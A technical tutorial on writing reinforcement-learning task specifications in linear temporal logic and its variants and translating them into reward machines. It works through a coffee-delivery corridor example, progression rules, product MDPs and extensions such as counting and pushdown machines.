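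The specification "coffee, then the office" doesn't have this problem, because it only determines which complete attempts earn the reward. Both routes satisfy it, discounting makes the shorter one worth more, and the agent can still choose any action in any cell. The learning algorithm can reintroduce the problem, as Toro Icarte and colleagues found when they derived options from a reward machine. So can careless wording such as "visit cell 0, then the office", which described the original corridor correctly but rules out the second coffee machine.

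### Advice that rules nothing out

A designer who isn't sure what the best policy looks like can offer advice instead. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) adds advice written in linear temporal logic (LTL) to R-MAX, an algorithm that learns how its environment works by heading for the nearest action it hasn't yet tried. The modified algorithm prefers untried actions that seem to lead towards the next advised event and postpones those that seem to violate the advice.

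The algorithm only postpones actions, so it eventually tries every one it can reach. Even with bad advice, it therefore converges to an optimal policy in a deterministic environment and to a near-optimal one otherwise.

Advice can still delay finding the best policy. In one test, the agent had to take a key to a door in a room with nails on the floor. With the advice "get the key and then go to the door", it quickly found a policy that followed the advice, but it took longer than plain R-MAX to find the best one. Advice is thus most useful when getting a decent policy soon matters more than eventually finding the best one.

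### The task, the prohibitions and the facts

The same experiments involved three kinds of knowledge that a designer should keep apart: what the task is, what is forbidden and how the world works. The agent had to cross four rooms in a row, using a key to open each door. Stepping on a nail brought a penalty, and falling into a hole ended the attempt.

Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to fetch each key and then go to a door wasn't enough either, because the agent kept falling into holes. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining the two worked best. To follow any of this advice, the agent also needed some knowledge of the world, so Toro Icarte and colleagues gave it a rough estimate, ignoring walls, of how many moves away each object was.

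The effect of a mistake in the specification depends on which part is wrong. If the task description is wrong, the agent learns to do the wrong thing. If a fact is wrong, such as a distance that ignores a wall, it only slows learning, provided the agent uses the fact as a hint. A wrong prohibition can exclude the best policy if the designer enforces it strictly.

How to enforce a prohibition is a separate choice. In the office example, breaking a decoration ends the attempt without a reward, so the agent may break many decorations before it learns not to. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real office. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces its specifications throughout training as well as in the final policy.

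### When the author and the agent perceive different things

The writer of a specification may want to mention things that the agent can't perceive. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot perceives its own position and the locations of items and people. Its owner wants it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. This rule depends on each guest's identity and age, which the robot doesn't perceive.

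Their solution is a *restraining bolt*, a separate component named after a device in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and tracks progress through the rule with a small state machine. It gives the robot only an extra reward for satisfying the rule and a number identifying the machine's current state. With two guests, 17 values are enough, one for each of the 16 combinations of items served and one for a broken rule. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the robot can learn an optimal policy by adding this number to its own state and using ordinary reinforcement learning.

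Another test used *Breakout*, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to remove bricks. The rule was to clear the columns from left to right. Two agents with different abilities learned to follow it with the same bolt, although neither perceived which bricks remained.

A restraining bolt reveals only part of the reward's structure. It gives the robot the memory it needs but not the rule, so the robot still can't work out what a step would have earned at another stage. The method also depends on a link between what the robot perceives and what the rule refers to. In the party example, the guests sit in fixed places, so the robot can learn which seat should not get alcohol. If they changed seats between attempts, it could not tell who was a minor before serving them. The bolt also doesn't prevent violations. It adds to the robot's existing reward for deliveries, so if the addition is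 too small, the robot may earn more by breaking the rule.

### When a specification is worth writing

A specification is likely to repay the work under these conditions:

- **The task has stages, alternatives or forbidden events.** If the task is only to keep a plasma at a certain height, a distance is enough.
- **Someone can say which attempts count as success.** This includes acceptable alternatives, such as a second coffee machine.
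- **A program can detect the relevant events.** *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes both a given specification and observable events, though some methods learn one or both from data.
- **Learning without it is expensive.** Even a random walker soon finds the reward in the five-cell corridor, so there is much more to gain in the 41-cell one.
- **Each clause can affect what the agent does.** Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes a grid where the agent must visit a "reset" cell if it has visited an "act" cell. An equally short route to the goal avoids the "act" cell, so an agent that takes it satisfies the clause without ever having to reset.

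## Writing the task as a logical formula

To write a task specification, the designer first chooses a set of events that a program can detect. She then combines them into a formula that is true of exactly the attempts that count as success.

### Choosing the events

Take the corridor again, with coffee in cell 0 and the office in cell 4. This time there is also a cell 5 beyond the office, with a vase that breaks if the agent enters. Three events are enough to describe the task:

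- $c$: the agent is at the coffee machine
- $o$: the agent is at the office
- $d$: the agent breaks a decoration

A *labelling function* reports which events are true at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, define it as a function $L : S \to 2^P$, where $P$ is the set of events and $2^P$ is the set of all its subsets. For the corridor it is

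$$L(0) = \{c\}, \quad L(4) = \{o\}, \quad L(5) = \{d\}, \quad L(1) = L(2) = L(3) = \emptyset.$$

Other versions also take the previous state and the action as inputs, so they can detect events such as "the agent bumped into a wall", which the cell number alone doesn't show.

On the best route, the agent enters cells 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The labelling function turns this route into the *trace* $\emptyset, \{c\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{o\}$. The person writing the task needs to know only the event names, not how the agent represents its situation. In a game modelled on Minecraft, Toro Icarte and colleagues used seven events, such as "got wood" and "used the factory", to describe tasks like making a rope or a bridge.

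The events can be too coarse. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the trace to contain enough information to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. Suppose the labelling function reported the same event $e$ for both the coffee machine and the office. An agent that goes left and then right would deliver coffee and produce the trace $\emptyset, \{e\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{e\}$. An agent that goes right and then left would produce the same trace without delivering coffee, so no formula about $e$ could distinguish the two.

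Having too many events also causes problems. With $n$ events there are $2^n$ possible event sets, which is 8 for three events and more than a million for twenty. Each event needs its own detector, which can make errors. Very fine-grained events, such as one for every cell, tie the formula to a single map.

### The operators of temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines events using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and operators that refer to time. The table shows whether formulas using the main temporal operators are true at step 1 of the trace $\emptyset, \{c\}, \{o\}$.

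| Operator | True at step $i$ if | Examples at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next") | $\varphi$ is true at step $i+1$ | $\mathbf{X}c$ is true, $\mathbf{X}o$ is false |
| $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or later | $\mathbf{F}o$ is true, $\mathbf{F}d$ is false |
| $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and at every later step | $\mathbf{G}\neg d$ is true, $\mathbf{G}\neg c$ is false |
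| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ | $\neg o\,\mathbf{U}\,c$ is true, $c\,\mathbf{U}\,o$ is false |

A trace *satisfies* a formula if the formula is true at its first step. "Until" is stronger here than in English. Someone can follow the instruction "stay inside until it rains" even if it never rains, but $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is false if $\psi$ is never true.

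LTL originally described programs that run forever, so its formulas refer to infinite traces, but most episodes end. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore use only *co-safe* formulas, which a finite trace can settle as true. "Eventually $c$" is co-safe because nothing later can undo a visit to the coffee machine. "Always not $d$" is not co-safe, because a decoration could still break later, but "not $d$ until $o$" is.

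Another solution is LTLf, which keeps the operators but evaluates them on finite traces. "Always" then means "until the end of the trace", and $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ is false at the last step because no step follows it. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, warn that some familiar formulas change meaning. On an infinite trace, $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}c$ ("always eventually $c$") means that the agent keeps returning to the coffee machine. On a finite trace, it means only that the agent is there at the last step, because "eventually" cannot refer to anything after that step. The trace $\emptyset, \emptyset, \{c\}$ satisfies the formula, while $\{c\}, \{c\}, \emptyset$ violates it.

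### The coffee task as a formula

"Fetch coffee, then reach the office, never breaking a decoration" becomes

$$\varphi = \neg d\;\mathbf{U}\;\bigl(c \wedge \neg d \wedge (\neg d\;\mathbf{U}\;(o \wedge \neg d))\bigr).$$

The inner "until" describes the second half of the task, in which the agent reaches the office without breaking anything on the way. The outer "until" requires the agent to break nothing before it reaches the coffee machine and to complete the second half from there.

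Three traces show how the formula works:

- **Coffee, then office:** $\emptyset, \{c\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{o\}$. The agent is at the office at step 6 and breaks nothing, so the inner "until" is true at step 2. The agent is also at the coffee machine at step 2, so the whole outer bracket is true there. Nothing breaks at step 1, so the trace satisfies $\varphi$.
- **Office, then coffee:** $\emptyset, \{o\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{c\}$. The agent is at the coffee machine only at step 6, and no visit to the office follows. The trace violates $\varphi$ if the episode ends here, but four more steps to the right would satisfy it.
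- **Vase, then coffee, then office:** $\emptyset, \{o\}, \{d\}, \{o\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{c\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{o\}$. The agent delivers the coffee, but it broke the vase at step 3, before reaching the coffee machine at step 8. Nothing it does later can make $\varphi$ true.

The formula also determines the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 on the step when its trace first satisfies the formula and 0 on every other step.

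### Mistakes in writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. The project began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they surveyed three classes of logic students and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Participants explained formulas in English, wrote formulas from English sentences and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. They made the most errors when writing formulas, and the researchers' errors were similar to the students'.

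It is easy to mistranslate "fetch coffee and go to the office" as $\mathbf{F}c \wedge \mathbf{F}o$. The English suggests that the coffee comes first, but the trace that visits the office first also satisfies this formula. Both orders take 6 steps in the corridor, so the agent would earn the same return of 0.59 and might never deliver any coffee. The formula $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}o)$ requires the agent to go to the office after fetching the coffee.

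A designer can also use "and" deliberately to leave the order free. For five errands $e_1, \dots, e_5$ followed by a visit to the office, she can write

$$\mathbf{F}(e_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}o) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathbf{F}(e_5 \wedge \mathbf{F}o).$$

Five short clauses then cover all 120 orders. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same pattern for their bridge task, in which the agent must get wood and iron in either order and then visit the factory.

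Another mistake is to end a prohibition too early. The formula $\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(c \wedge \mathbf{F}o)$ protects the decorations only until the agent reaches the coffee machine. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) show this in a grid where the agent must avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one, then go to a green one. The best policy walks around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to reach green. They intended this behavior, but a designer who wanted the agent never to touch blue would need a different formula.

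A single visit to the coffee machine satisfies $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}c)$, because "eventually" includes the present step. Adding "next", as in $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{F}c)$, requires the agent to be at the machine again at a later step. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses this pattern to put several goals in strict order. In the corridor, the pattern still doesn't guarantee two separate visits, because an agent in cell 0 can push against the wall and stay at the machine for another step. The formula $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{F}(\neg c \wedge \mathbf{F}c))$ requires the agent to leave the machine and come back.

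### Choosing a language

LTLf is a good default for tasks that end and depend on yes-or-no events. The alternatives are useful for other tasks.

| Language | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf | Tasks with an end and yes-or-no events | No degrees of success |
| Geometric LTL | Tasks without a fixed end | The designer has to choose how fast operators expire |
| Truncated LTL and signal temporal logic | Measured quantities, such as distances | The measure of success depends on the whole history |
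| First-order temporal logic | Events defined by arithmetic or by data records | A solver has to check the events |
| Temporal behaviour trees | Quotas, repetitions and tasks with many parts | More reward settings to adjust |
| A reward machine drawn by hand | Small tasks with different rewards for different outcomes | Many states if the order is free |

LTLf can't express some simple patterns, such as De Giacomo and Vardi's example of a trace with an even number of steps. Their extension, LDLf, can express such patterns because it adds regular expressions, and reasoning in LDLf is no harder than in LTLf in the worst case.

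Another variant refers to the past, as in "the agent is at the office, it was at the coffee machine earlier, and it has never broken a decoration". According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020), such formulas can express the same tasks as LTLf, and computing the corresponding state machine takes exponentially less computation in the worst case. The designer has to write the formula in this form from the start, because converting an existing LTLf formula takes a lot of computation.

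### Tasks without an end

Littman and colleagues designed geometric LTL for tasks such as "stay in the safe area forever", which can be impossible to learn from an ordinary LTL formula. Suppose a robot leaves the safe area with probability $p$ on each step. It stays there forever with probability 1 if $p = 0$, but with probability 0 if $p$ is any larger. No fixed number of trials can rule out a tiny positive $p$, so the robot can't reliably distinguish an action that keeps it safe forever from one that eventually lets it leave.

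In geometric LTL, each operator has a constant probability of expiring on every step. If that probability is 0.1, the robot has to stay in the safe area for only about ten steps on average. It succeeds with probability of about

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + p},$$

which is 0.99 for $p = 0.001$ and 0.91 for $p = 0.01$. A small error in the agent's estimate of $p$ now has only a small effect. The expiry works much like discounting, and it also encourages the agent to finish early.

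Littman and colleagues also argue that formulas carry over between environments better than numerical penalties do. In their example, one route passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability $1-p$ and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal without touching a bad state should always prefer the second route, since the first never succeeds.

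Suppose the goal earns 1, each step in a bad state costs $r$, and $\gamma = 0.8$. The first route is worth $0.8 - r$, and the second is worth $0.8(1-p) - 5pr$. The second is better only if

$$r(1 - 5p) > 0.8p.$$

For $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. For $p = 0.2$ or more, no penalty works, because a larger $r$ also makes getting stuck worse. Under the formula "not bad until goal", the second route is better for every $p$ below 1. The formula works because the agent's state now records whether it has touched a bad state, but this memory increases the number of states, from 25 to 98 in the coloured grid.

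### Measuring how nearly a trace succeeds

A yes-or-no formula gives the same result for a robot that stops 10 centimetres short of the office and one that never moves. Truncated LTL and signal temporal logic (STL) instead build formulas from inequalities such as $x < 0.5$ and assign each trace a *robustness value*, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the value indicates how far the trace is from the boundary between the two.

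Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, compute the value with a few rules:

- The value of $f(s) < k$ is $k - f(s)$.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller value, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the remaining steps, and "eventually" the largest.

Suppose a robot moves smoothly along the corridor. It has to come within half a metre of the coffee machine at 0 ($x < 0.5$), then within half a metre of the office at 4 ($x > 3.5$). Its positions are 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, 1.5, 2.9 and 3.2. The robustness of "eventually coffee, and from there eventually office" is

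$$\rho = \max_t \min\Bigl(0.5 - x_t,\; \max_{t' \ge t}\,(x_{t'} - 3.5)\Bigr).$$

The best choice of $t$ is the third position, where the coffee part has a value of $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. The highest value of the office part after that is $3.2 - 3.5 = -0.3$. The robustness is the smaller of the two, $-0.3$, so the robot fails by 0.3 metres. If it ended at 3.8 instead, the office part would have a value of 0.3 and the robustness would rise to 0.2.

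Li and colleagues used robustness as the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to reach goals and avoid obstacles. The arm learned faster than with hand-made rewards and reached higher robustness, partly because only their method trained directly on robustness. They preferred truncated LTL to STL because STL, as they describe it, needs a time limit on every operator. Newer versions of STL make these limits optional, so a designer can use them only for real deadlines.

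Robustness has several weaknesses as a reward. In the example, moving from 3.8 to 3.9 doesn't change it, because the coffee visit now sets the margin. It also depends on how close the robot came to the coffee earlier, which its current position doesn't show. A policy can also have high average robustness and still fail sometimes. One that succeeds with robustness 2.0 in 90% of attempts and fails with -0.5 in the rest averages 1.75, far more than one that always succeeds with 0.2.

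In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore reward the agent for progressing through a machine with clocks instead. In one test, the agent had to move a measured quantity above 3 and then below −3, return it to the middle within 30 steps of each visit, and keep it between −6 and 6 throughout. Over five training runs per method, their approach learned faster and satisfied long tasks more often than methods that used robustness as the reward. The machine's memory can grow without limit, so they cap it and discard new entries once it is full.

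STL formulas can also serve as events in an ordinary reward machine. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) tested this on grids where the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 cells wide, five training runs with the machine averaged a reward of 0.979, compared with 0.197 without it. The lower average is consistent with one success in five runs. This comparison provides little evidence about STL itself, because the baseline had no reward machine and the task needs only two yes-or-no events.

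Their cart-pole test makes better use of the logic. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. In some training runs, the agent just stayed near A, where it already earned a modest reward. The researchers added an STL event that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps. The agent then learned the full task in all ten runs.

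### Replacing hand-written detectors with arithmetic

A labelling function is usually another black box, since the formula contains the name of an event but not the rule for detecting it. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) puts the rule in the formula, using a first-order temporal logic. The designer writes $(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < r^2$ instead of naming an event "at the checkpoint", and a general-purpose solver checks the inequality at every step. The same approach can handle conditions such as "the box has this ID and weighs less than 10 kilograms". Reasoning in the full logic is undecidable, so the paper uses a restricted version that doesn't compare a variable's values across steps.

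The experiment used a simulated car and four parking tasks, with 20 runs per method. In the hardest task, the car had to visit two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular spot at the right angle. The only method that learned this task combined hindsight relabelling with records of the reward each step would have earned at other stages of the task. All the methods used the same formulas, so the experiment compares learning methods, not specification languages. The advantage of the logic is that the designer can define a new task by writing a formula, without programming new detectors.

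### Trees and hand-drawn machines

A *temporal behaviour tree* has STL formulas at its leaves and combines them with operators such as "in sequence", "at least $M$ of these", "any of these" and "repeat". For the coffee task, one branch would contain the sequence "coffee, then office" and a parallel branch "never break a decoration". Trees are especially compact for quotas. "Visit at least three of five targets" takes one node, whereas an LTL formula must list the ten possible combinations.

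In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) also use the tree to plan training. The agent first learns the leaves, then larger and larger branches. They compared this method with several others over 20 training runs of 2 million steps each. The table shows how often the trained agents satisfied the specification.

| Task | Behaviour tree | STL robustness only | Automaton | Reward for success only |
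|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue (grid) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Red, then blue, three times (grid) | 99% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Reach a goal and avoid obstacles (grid) | 85% | 74% | 45% | 38% |
| Reach a goal and avoid hazards (continuous) | 64% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The tree did no better than plain robustness on the first two tasks, but it helped when the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding something. On the continuous task, success fell to 37% without the staged training and to 0% without an extra penalty for entering hazards. The method needs this penalty because robustness records only the worst violation, so an agent inside a hazard gains nothing by leaving. The result is also fragile. Eight of the 20 runs succeeded in at least 90% of attempts, but two never succeeded, and lowering one discount setting from 1 to 0.995 reduced success to zero.

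A designer can also skip the formula and draw the reward machine directly. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes reward machines as a flexible way to represent tasks, whether or not they come from another formal language. A machine can give different rewards for different outcomes, such as 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, whereas a single formula is only true or false. It can also track whether a number of steps is even. The machine for the coffee task is easy to draw because it needs only a few states. But for five errands in any order, the machine needs 32 states just to track which errands the agent has done, while the formula needs five clauses.

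## Turning the formula into a reward machine

A formula determines whether a whole attempt succeeds, but the agent needs a reward after every step. A program can translate the formula into a *reward machine*, a finite state machine that reads the events of each step, tracks progress through the task and outputs the reward.

### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$, given a set of events $P$ and an environment with states $S$ and actions $A$.

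- $U$ is a finite set of machine states in which the task is still under way.
- $u_0 \in U$ is where the machine starts each episode.
- $F$ contains the terminal states, also finite in number. The episode ends when the machine reaches one of them.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U \cup F$ is the transition function. It gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the set of events that are true at this step.
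- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ is the reward function. It assigns to each machine state a complete reward function over steps in the environment.

This last part lets the machine reward the agent for approaching first the coffee machine and then the office. The coffee task needs only a *simple reward machine*, in which $\delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ outputs a number that depends on the machine state and the events. Simple reward machines are a special case of general ones, and any Markovian reward can be written as a general machine with a single state.

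### Rewriting the formula after each step

One way to build the machine is *progression*, a procedure by Bacchus and Kabanza that rewrites a formula after each step into what remains to be done. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) lists the rules. If $\sigma$ is the set of events at the current step, then:

- An event becomes "true" if it is in $\sigma$ and "false" otherwise.
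- For "not", "and" and "or", the procedure rewrites each part separately.
- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ becomes $\varphi$.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2$ becomes $\text{prog}(\varphi_2, \sigma) \vee \bigl(\text{prog}(\varphi_1, \sigma) \wedge (\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2)\bigr)$.

Under the rule for "until", either $\varphi_2$ holds now, or $\varphi_1$ holds now and the whole "until" formula must hold at the next step. A trace satisfies a formula exactly when the rest of the trace, after the first step, satisfies the rewritten formula.

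The coffee formula is easier to rewrite with a name for its second half, "reach the office without breaking a decoration":

$$\psi = \neg d\;\mathbf{U}\;(o \wedge \neg d), \qquad \varphi = \neg d\;\mathbf{U}\;(c \wedge \neg d \wedge \psi).$$

Starting from $\varphi$, the possible events in the corridor have these effects:

- **Nothing happens.** The bracket is false because $c$ is false. Nothing broke, so $\varphi$ carries over unchanged.
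- **The agent gets coffee.** In the bracket, $c$ and $\neg d$ become true and $\psi$ carries over, so the rule yields $\psi \vee \varphi$. Any trace that satisfies $\varphi$ also satisfies $\psi$, since fetching coffee on the way is one way of reaching the office. The result therefore simplifies to $\psi$.
- **The agent reaches the office.** It has no coffee yet, so $\varphi$ again carries over.
- **The agent breaks a decoration.** Both sides of the "or" become false, and so does the formula.

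An empty step or another visit to the coffee machine leaves $\psi$ unchanged. Reaching the office makes it true, and breaking a decoration makes it false. No further formulas appear, so the translation is complete. Each formula becomes a machine state, and the machine outputs 1 on the step that makes the formula true.

| Machine state | What remains | No event | $c$ | $o$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
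| $u_0$ | $\varphi$ | $u_0$, reward 0 | $u_1$, reward 0 | $u_0$, reward 0 | failure, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ | $\psi$ | $u_1$, reward 0 | $u_1$, reward 0 | success, reward 1 | failure, reward 0 |

The machine has two non-terminal states and two terminal ones. The table would need more columns for buildings where two events can happen in the same cell. For example, if the coffee machine stood inside the office, $c$ and $o$ would be true on the same step, and $\varphi$ would become true immediately. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine for this task instead moves to $u_1$ whenever the agent gets coffee, so it would need another step in the office. The two machines behave the same way in the corridor and in Toro Icarte and colleagues' office environment because no cell in either has two events.

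Progression handles choices of order in the same way. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a task in which a robot collects an orange and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. After the orange flag, the remaining task is "avoid yellow until blue", and after the blue flag it is "avoid yellow until orange". The resulting reward machine has three working states.

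An agent can also use the remaining formula directly. In *LTL2Action* (2021), the agent's neural network receives the formula along with the environment state, and progression updates the formula after every step. Each episode has a new task, so the agent learns to follow formulas in general and doesn't need a separate reward machine for each one.

### Running a trace

Suppose the agent goes to the office empty-handed, turns back for the coffee and then delivers it. The machine processes the 10 steps as follows.

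| Step | Cell entered | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | $o$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 3–5 | 3, 2, 1 | none | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | $c$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 7–9 | 1, 2, 3 | none | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | $o$ | success | 1 |

Steps 2 and 10 are the same move, from cell 3 to cell 4, and produce the same event. They earn different rewards because the machine is in $u_0$ the first time and in $u_1$ the second.

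If the agent had gone right again at step 3, it would have broken the vase in cell 5. The machine would have moved to the failure state and ended the episode. Without that state, the agent could continue an episode it can no longer win.

### Combining the corridor with the machine

The reward depends on the machine state, so the agent needs to know the machine state as well as its cell. The *product MDP* is the decision process whose states are pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. While the task is under way, its transition probabilities are

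$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The environment state changes as before, and the machine state updates according to the events. The reward for a step now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markovian. Moving right always earns 0 from $\langle 3, u_0 \rangle$ and 1 from $\langle 3, u_1 \rangle$.

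Six cells and four machine states make 24 pairs, but the agent can reach only ten of them. For example, it can't be in cell 0 with the machine still in $u_0$, because entering cell 0 moves the machine to $u_1$. Two of the ten pairs are terminal. The table shows the highest possible return from each of the other eight, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Machine state | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
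|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee) | – | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| $u_1$ (coffee) | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

The values rise to the left in the first row and to the right in the second, so the best action in cell 2 is left in $u_0$ and right in $u_1$. The second row also matches the limits that Q-learning approached when the agent started with the coffee in hand. Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee applies again because the product is an ordinary MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task.

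The agent doesn't need the transition probabilities to use the product. It takes a step in the environment, passes the events to the machine and notes the new machine state, so a program can create each pair of environment and machine states when the agent reaches it. The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) does this to avoid building a large product in advance.

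### One format for many languages

A designer might prefer LTLf for one task and a regular expression for another. Without a common format, researchers would have to write a new learning algorithm for each language. *LTL and Beyond*, a 2019 paper by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, proposed reward machines as that format. Its source languages include LTLf, past-time logic, LDLf, regular expressions and parts of TLA+, a language for describing concurrent software.

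The designer writes a list of pairs $(r_1 : \varphi_1), \dots, (r_n : \varphi_n)$, each with a reward and a formula. The formulas may be in different languages. The translation then has two steps:

1. Turn each formula into a *deterministic finite automaton*, a state machine that accepts or rejects a trace instead of outputting rewards.
2. Run all the automata side by side. The machine state is the list of their current states, and the reward is the sum of the $r_k$ whose automata have just accepted.

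If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the machine has at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states. The machine for the five errands has 32 states because each errand has its own automaton with two states, "done" and "not done".

Under this definition, the agent earns $r_k$ on every step at which the trace so far satisfies $\varphi_k$. If the formula is "eventually office", the agent would earn the reward again on each step after its first visit. Camacho and colleagues prevent this by adding a clause to their coffee formula that allows an agent that has had coffee to be at the office only on the last step. The corridor's machine prevents it by ending the episode at success.

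### Large machines and tasks that need counting

A short formula can produce a large reward machine. The task "be at the office exactly ten steps after a visit to the coffee machine" is written $\mathbf{F}(c \wedge \mathbf{X}^{10} o)$, where $\mathbf{X}^{10}$ stands for ten "next" operators in a row. The reward machine has to track which of the last ten steps were visits to the coffee machine, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ working states. With twenty steps, it needs more than a million.

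In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length $n$, on the order of $2^{2^n}$. The standard translation first builds an automaton that may have several possible next states, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. It then makes this automaton deterministic by tracking every set of states it could be in, which can cause a second exponential increase. Camacho and colleagues give this bound for LTLf but note that existing translation tools work well in practice.

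Some tasks have no reward machine. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can tell apart, and this rules out counting without a limit. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) use a task in which the agent has to observe A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it observed A. A machine with 100 states can't represent this task for every number. At least two of the counts of A from 0 to 100 must leave it in the same state, so it can't require a different number of Cs for each.

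Bester and colleagues add a counter. Their machine for the letter task has two working states:

- In the first, each A adds 1 to the counter, and a B moves the machine to the second.
- In the second, each C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches 0, the agent earns 1 and the episode ends.

A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives reward machines a stack instead of counters. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent entry, which suits tasks such as returning through a series of rooms in reverse order.

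A counter keeps the machine small, but the agent still has to learn what to do at each count. Each state in the product is now a triple of environment state, machine state and counter value. If episodes last up to 100 steps and the counter rises by at most 1 per step, the product can be about 100 times larger. An ordinary reward machine could also handle the letter task if the designer set a maximum count, but it would need a separate state for each value.

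### Tasks that never end

The formula $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}c \wedge \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}o$ requires a robot to keep returning to both the coffee machine and the office forever. Progression never turns this formula into "true", because the robot must still return to both places after each visit. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) therefore notes that an agent rewarded when the formula becomes true can learn only co-safe tasks.

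A *Büchi automaton* accepts infinite traces that visit an accepting state infinitely often. For the patrol, it alternates between waiting for the coffee machine and for the office, and passes through an accepting state after each full round.

A deterministic Büchi automaton can't express "eventually stay in the safe area forever", $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}\,\text{safe}$, because no finite part of the trace shows that the robot has entered the area for the last time. One alternative is a *Rabin automaton*, which can also require the run to visit certain states only finitely often. Its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

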